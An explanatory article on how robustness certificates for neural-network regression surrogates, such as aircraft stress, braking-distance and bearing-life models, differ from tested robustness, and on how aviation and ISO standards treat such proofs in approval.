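# Certified robustness of regression models in engineering approval, and how it differs from tested robustness

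## Regression models in engineering, and what it means to certify one

A regression model is a learned model that outputs one or more numbers, such as the stress in a wing panel, the service life left in a bearing or the distance an aircraft needs to stop. Engineers now often build these models as neural networks and use them in place of slow simulations. Real inputs are never exact, because sensors drift and many loads are estimates. Anyone relying on such a model in an aircraft or a power grid first needs to know how much a small input error can change the output. Testing measures this change on examples, while a robustness certificate is a proof that, for every input in a stated range, the output stays within a stated distance of the original prediction. The two methods rarely give the same number, so whoever accepts or rejects the model needs to know what each number means.

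### How a regression network computes its output

A basic neural network takes a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A widely used one is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. With one hidden layer, the whole calculation is

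f(x) = W₂ · max(W₁x + b₁, 0) + b₂

where x is the list of inputs, the W's are weights and the b's are biases. The last layer has no ReLU, so the output can be any number. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs come close to a set of known examples. After that they stay fixed, and f is an ordinary mathematical function about which one can prove things.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand, with one input and two hidden units:

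f(x) = 3 · max(x, 0) − 4 · max(x − 1, 0)

Suppose x is a load and f(x) is a stress. The stress rises by 3 per unit of load between 0 and 1, reaches 3 at x = 1, and falls by 1 per unit beyond that. Industrial networks work the same way but with more terms. For example, *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) examines an Airbus model that computes 81 stresses from 216 loads.

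### Why engineers replace simulations

Many of these networks are surrogates, fast learned models that replace a slower simulation or physical calculation, called the reference. Engineers run the reference many times, train the network on the results, and then query the network instead.

Regression models can save a lot of computation. One high-fidelity airflow simulation of a race car takes tens of thousands of core-hours, according to *Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026), a project of IBM and the car maker Dallara. On power grids, learned models can evaluate thousands of operating points in the time one conventional optimization takes, according to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025). *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) explains that authorities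 have already validated physics models for aircraft braking distance, but these models usually need too much memory and computing time to run on board.

A surrogate that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong somewhere. Zafar (2026), in *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing and Aircraft*, warns that predictions good enough for early design may not be reliable enough for a database of aerodynamic loads or for certification. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) reports that neural networks that schedule power-grid generators can come within 1% of the cheapest schedule on average, while their worst cases are orders of magnitude further off. Because of this gap, the paper argues against screening models by their worst case, which is computationally demanding and makes them look worse than they are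 in use. That objection seems fair where a bad answer costs some money and a conventional solver can take over, but it is much weaker for a braking distance that a crew relies on during landing.

### Two meanings of "certify"

The European Union's aviation safety regulation defines certification as recognition, based on an assessment, that a product, part, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. An authority attests this compliance by issuing a certificate, and the design of every aircraft, engine or propeller within the regulation's scope needs one.

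In mathematics, a certificate is a statement that a function's output stays within a limit for every input in a given set, either with certainty or at a fixed level of confidence. No authority takes part, and the statement's truth doesn't depend on whether anyone installs the network.

People who work on aircraft software use "certification" for both an authority's decision and a mathematical proof, sometimes within a few sentences. The abstract of the talk *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* first uses it for the processes that critical applications must pass, and two sentences later for proofs about machine learning models. It is clearer to call the decision *approval* and the proof a *certificate*. A certificate can serve as evidence for approval. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency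 (EASA), describes how the agency and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace explored that use on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings. But a proof that an output moves by at most 5% does not show that 5% is safe, that the training data were sound or that the software on board matches the network that was analysed.

### The perturbation set and the tolerance

Provable properties of networks mostly share one form, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) sets out: if the input lies in one set, then the output lies in another. For a regression model the input set is usually a perturbation set, meaning all the inputs that count as close enough to a given input x. It might contain every list of sensor readings in which each value is within 5% of the original. The output set comes from the output tolerance τ, the largest change that the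 engineering requirement allows. The model is locally stable at x if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every x′ in the perturbation set.

Regression differs from classification, the task on which most of this research began, in that someone has to choose the tolerance. A classifier picks one label from a list, normally the one with the highest score. Its scores can change by any amount as long as no other label overtakes the chosen one. The point where another label would overtake it, called the decision boundary, serves as the pass mark, so nobody has to choose a number.

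A regression output has no class boundary. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) points out that any change in the input should be expected to change the output somewhat, so it makes no sense to require an unchanged output, as one does for a classifier. Nguyen and Raff also wrote that they could not see how to carry provable defences over from classifiers. That step turns out to be easy once someone has fixed a tolerance. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) computes three scores from the output y and its permitted limits: min(y − y_min, y_max − y), y_min − y, and y − y_max. The first score is the highest exactly when y lies between the limits. "Within limits" can then be treated as a class label, and attacks built for classifiers work on the regression model.

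Choosing the tolerance is still hard, because it can be too strict as well as too loose. If a stress is proportional to a load, a 5% rise in the load raises the true stress by 5%, and a tolerance of 3% would reject a perfectly accurate model. Nguyen and Raff met the same problem in training and based the allowance on the data. They did not penalise a change in output smaller than the difference between a training example's value and that of its nearest neighbour. For approval, people who know the structure and what the prediction is for have to choose the tolerance. Airbus's stress experts, for example, settled on 5% for most of the range.

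The right limit for a model depends as much on its intended use as on the physics. Dallara set two thresholds for its race-car surrogate before looking at the results, one for "usability" and one for replacing the simulation. These limited error against the simulation rather than instability, but setting a stability limit involves the same kind of choice. Thumiger and colleagues report that the drag predictions met the usability threshold for all 20 parts of the car, but met the replacement threshold for only 18.

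### What a search finds and what a proof guarantees

Engineers can test a network by sampling the perturbation set at random or by running an attack, which is a directed search for an input in the set that breaks the tolerance. The search usually takes small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, while staying inside the set. Finding such an input proves that the network can break the tolerance, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on it. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have missed an input that breaks the tolerance. Ducoffe quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

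A verifier analyzes the network's formula instead of trying inputs one at a time. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. A sound but incomplete verifier can return a proof or no answer, and no answer does not mean that the model is unstable. In practice, complete verifiers also return no answer when they reach a time limit.

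Soundness is essential in a neural network verification tool. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual contest for these tools, which gives 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for an unknown result or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer.

Searches and proofs approach the same quantity from opposite sides, as the survey *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) puts it. That quantity is the true worst case, the largest change in output anywhere in the perturbation set. A search reports the largest change it came across, which cannot exceed the true one. A sound verifier reports a limit that no input can exceed, which cannot be less than the true one. Hence

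found worst case ≤ true worst case ≤ proved bound.

The small network from earlier shows all three. Let the load be 1, so that the output is 3, and let the perturbation set run from 0.5 to 1.5. A gradient search that starts just above 1 moves up to 1.5, where the output is 2.5, and stops there, so the found worst case is a change of 0.5. The true worst case is at 0.5, where the output is 1.5, a change of 1.5. A crude proof that lets each hidden unit take its least favourable value separately puts the output between −0.5 and 4.5, and so proves a bound of 3.5 on the change. This bound is valid but pessimistic, because an output of −0.5 would need the load to be 0.5 and 1.5 at once.

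The true value is 1.5, so the search result of 0.5 is too low by 1.0 and the proven bound of 3.5 is too high by 2.0. If the tolerance is 1, the model breaks the requirement, but the search does not reveal it. If the tolerance is 2, the model meets the requirement, but this proof cannot show it.

Without the exact answer, an engineer would see only 0.5 and 3.5 and could not tell how to divide the difference. Finding the exact answer is an NP-complete problem for ReLU networks, as *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even the contest's organisers generally do not know the right answer to a test case in advance. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, which must supply an input that breaks the property.

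Work on image classifiers suggests that both parts of the gap can matter. Better attacks sometimes remove much of it. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) repaired three weaknesses in a standard attack. In the best case, this brought the share of images that survived the attack to within 0.46 percentage points of the proved minimum. Exact solving removes the gap entirely when it finishes. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found either a certificate or a counterexample for every test image on two of its networks.

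### The same inequality for distances

Sometimes the engineer fixes the output tolerance and asks how large an input error can be before the model exceeds it. The international standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), allows a stability requirement in either form, as a check that the variation is under a given threshold or as a search for the largest stable domain. The second form gives a radius, the greatest distance from x within which the output stays inside the tolerance. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) states its certificates this way, with a chosen tolerance and a certified radius around the model's own prediction.

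For radii the order reverses:

proved radius ≤ true radius ≤ radius at which an attack succeeds.

A cautious proof underestimates the radius, and a weak attack overestimates it. In the small network with a tolerance of 1, the crude proof guarantees a radius of 1/7, or about 0.14, while the true radius is 1/3. The upward-only search first exceeds the tolerance just past a distance of 1, about three times the true radius. Readers have to check whether a paper reports a radius or an output change, because "lower bound" means the guaranteed side for a radius and the tested side for an output change.

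In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the proved radii for untrained image networks were one-third to one-half of the radii at which an attack succeeded. Versions of the same kind of proof that used more computation barely narrowed the gap.

### A stable model can be wrong

If we replace the small network with the function f(x) = 3 for every load, the found worst case, true worst case and proved bound are all zero. This function passes any tolerance over any perturbation set, but it is useless as a stress model. Nguyen and Raff note that a constant output would also perfectly satisfy their own training penalty, and they rely on the ordinary accuracy term to prevent it. Anyone who trains for stability faces this risk in practice. A plot of training results in Ducoffe's 2024 slides has a region marked "Stable but not accurate".

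This failure, in which a model's answer stays the same when the correct answer changes, has occurred in certified models. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), researchers slightly altered 100 images, aiming to change what a human would see in them. A model with a certified defence gave its original answer for 96 of them, including some that people now labelled differently.

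A certificate of local stability compares the model with itself. It does not show that the prediction at the centre of the perturbation set was right in the first place, a point that *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) makes about security, where the input under certification may already be the product of an attack. To say anything about error one has to bring in the reference. Write r for the reference. Then for any x′ in the perturbation set,

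|f(x′) − r(x′)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − r(x)| + |r(x) − r(x′)|.

The certificate limits the change in the model, |f(x′) − f(x)|. One run of the simulation at x gives the error there, |f(x) − r(x)|. The change in the reference, |r(x) − r(x′)|, depends on the physics, so analysing the network cannot determine it. If the certificate limits the model's change to 5 units of stress, the error at x is 2, and the true stress can change by 5, the model could be off by as much as 12 somewhere in the set even though the certificate holds.

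## What regulators and standards ask for

No aviation authority currently requires a robustness certificate for a regression model, and none has published a limit on how much such a model's output may change. Authorities want evidence that a learned model is stable, but they let the applicant choose how to provide it. The new guidance for learned models extends the approval process for ordinary software, so where a proof could fit depends on that process.

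### How airborne software is normally approved

The common standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together (EUROCAE calls it ED-12C). EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept it as a means of compliance. The standard sorts software into levels by what a failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The worse the possible failure, the more evidence the developer has to produce.

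Developers turn system requirements into software requirements, then into a design, then into code. They record the links so that they can trace each requirement to some code and each piece of code back to a requirement. They write the tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches some piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for, and coverage is useful mainly because it exposes the last case.

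*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded commercial crash was caused by a failure in software built and certified under DO-178. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are not exceptions, because the flight-control software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong.

### Why code coverage says little about a trained network

A network's behaviour comes from its weights, which are data. Its code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the nonlinear function. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% code coverage, because every input passes through the whole loop.

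Counting both sides of each ReLU as a branch barely helps. In the small network from the previous section, f(x) = 3 · max(x, 0) − 4 · max(x − 1, 0), a test at a load of −1 leaves both hidden units at zero, and a test at a load of 2 makes both positive, so two tests cover every branch. The network predicts stresses of 0 and 2 in these tests, but neither test shows the peak stress of 3 at a load of 1, or how steeply the stress falls below that load.

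Traceability fails too. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, notes that no layer, neuron, weight or line of code represents a design choice that an engineer could trace to a particular requirement. The models discussed here do give the same output for the same input every time, if the software and machine are the same, because their weights stay fixed after training. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore wrong about these models when it blames a trained network for breaking DO-178C's assumption that the same input always produces the same output. The proofs described in the previous section would not apply to a network that behaved randomly. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the problem better. They explain that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but that the logic behind them comes from learned correlations and not from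 requirements that a person wrote.

Formal analysis can find unintended behaviour that coverage misses. Cofer's slides include a collision-avoidance network that engineers analysed with Marabou, a neural network verifier. As they expected, the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction at a dangerously close distance. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

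### What a proof can replace under DO-333

RTCA published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, alongside DO-178C in 2011. It lets an applicant use mathematical proof in place of some reviews and tests. The applicant must state the property in a notation with an exact meaning, and justify the method's soundness and every assumption behind the analysis. Some tests on the target hardware are still necessary because a proof about a model or its source code does not establish how the finished program runs on a real processor.

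Replacing structural coverage takes more work. The applicant must show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or extraneous code. A certificate of local stability could help with the first condition. Showing that the requirements are complete is much harder, because engineers often train a network when they cannot write down everything it should do. It is easier for a surrogate than for a network that recognises runways in camera images, for example, because the surrogate's reference already defines the right answer for every input. Proving that the surrogate agrees with the reference everywhere is a separate task, which a stability certificate does not address.

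### EASA's objectives for learned models

EASA addresses the missing link between requirements and weights through *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The usual V-shaped diagram of development, with design going down one side and verification up the other, becomes a W. In the first V, engineers prepare data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they implement the trained model in software or hardware and verify the result.

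EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 of March 2024 has three objectives on stability and robustness. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reproduces the wording of the first two. Under LM-11, the applicant should provide "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms". Under LM-12, the applicant should verify and document the stability of the trained model, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD", where ODD is the operating domain. LM-13 concerns the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions.

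Suppose engineers train a bearing-life network ten times from different random starting weights. If the ten networks predict very different lives for the same bearing, the training algorithm is unstable, which is a problem under LM-11. If one trained network's estimate drops from 1,000 hours to 700 when a sensor drifts by 1%, the problem falls under LM-12. LM-13 covers how the network behaves when the sensor fails and sends an extreme value.

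Research on "certified robustness" therefore mostly supplies evidence for EASA's *stability* objective, LM-12. An applicant who filed a local stability certificate as robustness evidence could leave LM-13 largely unaddressed. Even people who work with EASA use the terms differently. Cofer relates adversarial inputs to stability and keeps "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operating domain. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues say EASA's use of "robustness" covers adversarial inputs, outliers and edge cases.

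The word "whole" makes LM-12 demanding. Certificates at a thousand test points cover a small neighbourhood around each point but leave the space between those neighbourhoods uncovered. Statistical testing has the same limitation, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that it cannot satisfy EASA's objectives alone. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach EASA suggests is to divide the domain into small boxes and assess data density and model stability in each.

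None of EASA's three objectives specifies the size of the perturbation set or the output tolerance, so the applicant has to propose both.

In June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 03 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds material on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The objectives also have new identifiers. LM-12 corresponds to SU-LM-12, and LM-11 corresponds to SU-LM-05, which also includes material from an older objective on model selection and reproducible training.

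The concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA applies it to early projects through special conditions and other project-specific agreements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for now, the agency will accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and only where the learned part contains no level A or B items. A proof of robustness does not lift that restriction.

### The first European regulatory proposal

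Binding rules will take longer. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. In its summary, EASA describes the proposal as "a new set of detailed specifications on artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthiness" and links it to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The summary mentions no compulsory verification method or numerical limit.

EASA's proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Until then, applicants for approval of a stress or braking-distance model have to agree with the agency, project by project, on what evidence to provide.

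### The unfinished industry standard

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American engineering body SAE is writing a standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, that may eventually do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026, and supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027. The publication date has slipped from mid-2026, when Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it.

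The first edition will reportedly cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. A surrogate whose failure could be hazardous would have no agreed route to approval under this edition, however tight its proved bounds.

Cofer suggested a different dividing line in 2023. Simple networks could go as high as level A if they had a small number of numerical inputs with known minimum and maximum values. The applicant would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour through formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense training and test data. Larger networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet the objectives. This division seems sensible because the size of the input space determines which kinds of evidence are feasible. A grid with ten values per input needs 10,000 tests for four inputs but 10²¹⁶ for the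 216 loads in Airbus's stress model, which rules out dense testing for that model.

The committee's outline, as Cofer presented it then, includes using generalisation, stability and robustness to show that there is no unintended behaviour, but it does not require proof of any of the three. Engineers already design to the draft. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) specifies performance, stability and robustness requirements for a regression network, intended to comply with ED-324 and DO-178C. It uses a statistical method to check requirements on performance metrics, computing confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated samples from the test data to see how much a measured score varies.

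### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before it writes general guidance. It settles new questions in "issue papers", which record what evidence it will accept for a particular project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an issue paper for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. The function uses a compact neural network as a surrogate for a slower algorithm. The pilot makes the decision, and the function is at level D.

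Collins documented the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, recorded in an approved issue paper. The published list of evidence does not include formal proof. Its absence is reasonable for a level D advisory function, but it makes the case a weak precedent for a model whose errors could do more damage.

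The FAA has told industry in meetings that it expects each applicant to define requirements and provide evidence for six characteristics: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and data completeness. Sensitivity is the change in output when the input changes, so a proved bound on |f(x′) − f(x)| would be direct evidence for it. The FAA hasn't set a general limit, and the applicant writes the requirement for each system.

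The FAA's main objection to ED-324 is that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the model that ends up on the aircraft. This objection also favours certificates, because a certificate applies to the model itself, however it was developed. But the certificate only helps if the deployed software computes the same function as the certified model.

The committee circulated the draft in 2025 under a title that began "Process Standard", according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The current title has "Development and Assurance considerations" instead. It is unclear whether the FAA's objection contributed to the change.

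### What EASA's joint projects concluded

ForMuLA, the EASA and Collins project on bearing life, is the most direct official test of formal methods as a means of compliance. Its April 2023 report concluded that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of EASA's key objectives. The partners demonstrated this on the bearing network, whose estimates support maintenance on the ground.

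Collins describes the result more confidently than EASA does. Cofer, who works for Collins, says the project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for objectives "validated by EASA". The EASA summary says that the report recommends no specific method or tool, that the tools need further development in scalability and applicability, and that models with many inputs need more research. ForMuLA showed that a proof can supply relevant evidence for a modest regression network, but it did not show that EASA would accept the proof in an approval.

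EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis, which reported in May 2024. One of its three tasks was to evaluate ways of checking robustness and stability, using ForMuLA as an input. In the report, Galibert and colleagues present their recommendations as the contractors' opinion, which does not bind EASA.

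MLEAP's test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection for aircraft damage, and the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Only ACAS Xu resembles the models discussed here, because its networks replace large lookup tables. In the project's experiments on data quality, no single method was enough, every method needed expert interpretation, and the tests on speech data gave no helpful results. These findings concern the completeness of data rather than proofs about networks, but they matter to anyone relying on a certificate, because evidence about the data and proofs about the network cannot replace each other.

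### Standards outside aviation

The most specific guidance on proof is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023). It has criteria for stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability (which outputs a network can produce). It covers solvers, abstract interpretation (calculating with whole sets of inputs at once), reachability analysis and model checking. The user supplies the thresholds.

In a draft of part 3, ISO/IEC defines stability as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Taken literally, this definition would be awkward for regression because it rules out the output tolerance that part 2 allows.

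ISO/PAS 8800 is the main specification on AI safety in road vehicles. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, report that both it and ISO/IEC 24029 recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They describe a workflow from these standards in which a safety engineer identifies what must not happen, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and a formal methods expert translates those limits into a property that a tool can check. The three usually need several rounds to reach a valid specification.

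Standards for process plants are further behind. IEC 61511 covers automatic safety systems, such as those that shut a plant down when the pressure gets too high. Fink and colleagues note that it does not address the use of neural networks in these systems. It sets numerical targets for how often a safety function may fail, but a local stability certificate gives no failure probability, so an engineer could not use one directly to show that those targets are met.

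The table compares these texts. "Threshold" means a numerical limit on how much a model's output may change.

| Text | Status | Position on formal proof | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | In use | Permits it in place of some reviews and tests | None; coverage targets depend on the level |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance; proposed Issue 03 released June 2026 | Permits it | None; the applicant proposes one |
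| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed March 2026 | No requirement in EASA's summary | None in EASA's summary |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, for levels C and D | No requirement in the 2023 outline | None in the 2023 outline |
| FAA issue papers | Case by case | Permits it | The applicant defines one for each system |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Recommends it for high-risk systems | The user supplies one |
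| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Recommends it for high-risk systems | No general limit |
| IEC 61511 | In use | Does not consider neural networks | None; failure targets apply to the safety function |

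## Writing an engineering requirement as a property that can be proved

Aviation authorities leave the perturbation set and the output tolerance to the applicant, who must therefore turn a requirement such as "the estimate must not be unduly sensitive to sensor error" into a formula. The verifier checks only that formula. If the formula describes errors that no sensor makes, or sets an output limit that the physical system itself exceeds, the verifier will still return an answer, but it will have little to do with the requirement.

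### Four kinds of property

Most requirements on the models discussed here take one of four forms. In the table, f is the model, r is the reference, x is the original input and x′ is another input.

| Property | Formula | Engineering reading |
|---|---|---|
| Local stability | −τ ≤ f(x′) − f(x) ≤ τ for every x′ in the perturbation set | A small sensor error never changes the predicted stress by more than τ |
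| Monotonicity | If x′ has more wear than x and is otherwise the same, then f(x′) ≤ f(x) | More wear never lengthens the predicted life |
| Range rule | If a ≤ x ≤ b, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d | If the inputs lie in these ranges, the output lies in that one |
| One-sided safety | f(x) ≥ r(x) for every x in the operating domain | The predicted braking distance is never shorter than the reference distance |

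The small network from the first section, f(x) = 3 · max(x, 0) − 4 · max(x − 1, 0), satisfies the range rule "if the load is between 0 and 1, the stress is between 0 and 3". It violates the rule that more load never lowers the stress, because it predicts a stress of 3 at a load of 1 and only 2 at a load of 2. If the true stress were 2x, the network would overestimate it for loads up to 4/3 and underestimate it for higher loads.

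The first three properties concern only the network, so a verifier can check them using only its weights. One-sided safety also involves the reference, which is usually a large simulation program that no network verifier can analyse. The braking-distance work below includes two workarounds for this problem.

When a model has many outputs, each with its own limits, one number can cover all of them. Ducoffe's 2024 slides define it as follows. If output i has to stay between lᵢ and uᵢ, then

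g(x′) = maxᵢ max(fᵢ(x′) − uᵢ, lᵢ − fᵢ(x′))

is positive exactly when some output is outside its limits, and its size is the largest excess. The model is locally stable if g is never above zero in the perturbation set. For Airbus's stress model, with 81 outputs, this reduces 162 separate limits to one maximum.

Range rules are common on power grids. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a network predicts how to run a grid from the power demand. The tools check the physical conditions that power balances at every node, lines are not overloaded, generators stay within their capacity, and voltages stay within their limits. The power-flow equations need sines and cosines, which the file format for properties did not have, so the benchmark's designers added layers to the network that calculate how far each condition is violated. The property then became a simple limit on those new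 outputs. The same method works for many requirements that look too complicated for a verifier.

### Monotonicity around one point, and between any two

Engineers often check monotonicity only around a chosen test point x. They require f(x′) to be at most f(x) for every x′ obtained by increasing the wear in x. Since f(x) is a known number, this is a one-sided range rule, which any verifier can handle.

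This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because it compares each shifted prediction only with the prediction at x. Suppose the model predicts 1,000 hours of life at x, 700 hours with 5% more wear and 900 hours with 10% more. Both shifted predictions are below 1,000, so the model passes. But predicted life rises by 200 hours as the added wear grows from 5% to 10%, which the requirement was meant to rule out.

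The full monotonicity property covers every pair of inputs, so the verifier must analyze two copies of the network at once. The competition's format could not express this until this year. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0 can, and one of the new benchmarks contains 50 monotonicity properties of networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Four tools refuted all 50. Ordinary training alone apparently does not make a network monotone, but each refutation reveals a defect only if the lookup table that the network replaced was monotone.

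The word "monotonic" has a second use that can cause confusion. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) also applies it to a condition indicator whose values move in one direction through a time window. This describes the input data and doesn't constrain the network's output.

### Collins's bearing-life networks

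Collins Aerospace applied the first three kinds of property to the bearing-life estimator from ForMuLA, its project with EASA. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) provides the trained networks, the test data and the scripts that generate the properties, so that other groups can try their own tools on a realistic aerospace problem.

There are three networks, with roughly 60,000 to 262,000 parameters each. All are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at successive positions in the input. They take a window of sensor readings from several consecutive time steps, 400 to 800 numbers in all, and output a single number, the remaining life. Such an estimator can also take information about the flight phase, mission and environment as input.

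The scripts pick random points from the test data and build properties around them. For stability, between 2 and 16 of the inputs may vary by 5% to 40%, while the rest stay fixed. For monotonicity, inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20%. The range rules, which Collins calls "if-then" properties, require the predicted life to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. These rules get harder to check as the input ranges widen.

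Collins's requirements are broader than this, since they are meant to hold wherever the estimator is in use. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues replaced each global requirement with a set of local ones at the test points, because existing tools could check those efficiently. They left deriving a limit on the error this replacement introduces to future work. Their method first tries to prove each property with abstract interpretation, and also uses simulation to search for violations.

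EASA's summary of ForMuLA and the abstract by Kirov, Rollini and colleagues report successful demonstrations but give no counts. Counts are available from the 2026 competition, which used 62 of the Collins properties. Seven tools settled every one within the time limit, and found that 45 hold and 17 do not. The published totals combine the three kinds of property, so they do not show whether stability or monotonicity failed more often.

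Results from two other tools show the difference between searching for violations and proving that none exist. SobolBox, which only searches, found all 17 violations. It reported only one property as holding, and its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the violations. Without proofs that the remaining properties held, nobody could have known that SobolBox had found every violation.

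The 17 failures out of 62 are not a defect rate, because Collins varied the perturbation sizes widely to make properties of different difficulty. A bearing-life estimate that changes a lot when 16 readings are wrong by 40% may be reasonable. The small perturbations, on the other hand, may be too weak. Sixteen inputs are at most 4% of the total, so every stability certificate here assumes that at least 96% of the readings are exact, but a miscalibrated sensor would corrupt its readings at every time step in the window.

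### Airbus's two-zone tolerance

Percentages cause trouble near zero. If the predicted stress is 0.1, a 5% tolerance allows a change of 0.005, which no structural engineer would care about, and a prediction of exactly zero would allow no change at all. Airbus therefore uses a fixed allowance for small stresses and a percentage for larger ones. Ducoffe and colleagues let each of the 216 loads vary by 5% of its value, and set the tolerance for each output as

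τᵢ = 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, and τᵢ = 0.05 · |fᵢ(x)| if |fᵢ(x)| > 10.

They call this the "bow tie" because a plot of the permitted deviation has a narrow knot in the middle and two widening wings. If a single output leaves its band, the model fails at that test point. Users of the software can change these values.

The allowance drops at the boundary between the two zones, from 1 at a prediction of exactly 10 to about 0.5 (5% of the prediction) just above 10. It returns to 1 only when the prediction reaches 20.

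| Predicted stress | Allowed change | As a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 10.1 | 0.505 | 5% |
| 15 | 0.75 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 40 | 2 | 5% |

A change of 0.8 is therefore acceptable at a prediction of 9.9 but a violation at 10.1. The zone depends on the model's own prediction, so a slight underestimate near the threshold can double the allowance. If nobody has a physical reason for the jump, the experts can easily remove it by setting the fixed allowance to 0.5, which makes the requirement stricter for small stresses, or by using the larger of 1 and 5%, which makes it looser between 10 and 20. They should make this change before anyone sees the test results.

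### When the physics breaks the requirement

A more serious problem is that an accurate model can fail even when the tolerance is the same percentage as the input error. In an invented example (not from Airbus), the true stress is 3a − 2b, where a and b are two loads that partly cancel. At a = b = 20 the stress is 60 − 40 = 20, so the two-zone tolerance allows a change of 1. If a rises by 5% to 21 and b falls by 5% to 19, the stress becomes 63 − 38 = 25. The true stress has changed by five times the allowance, so a model that predicted it exactly would fail the requirement.

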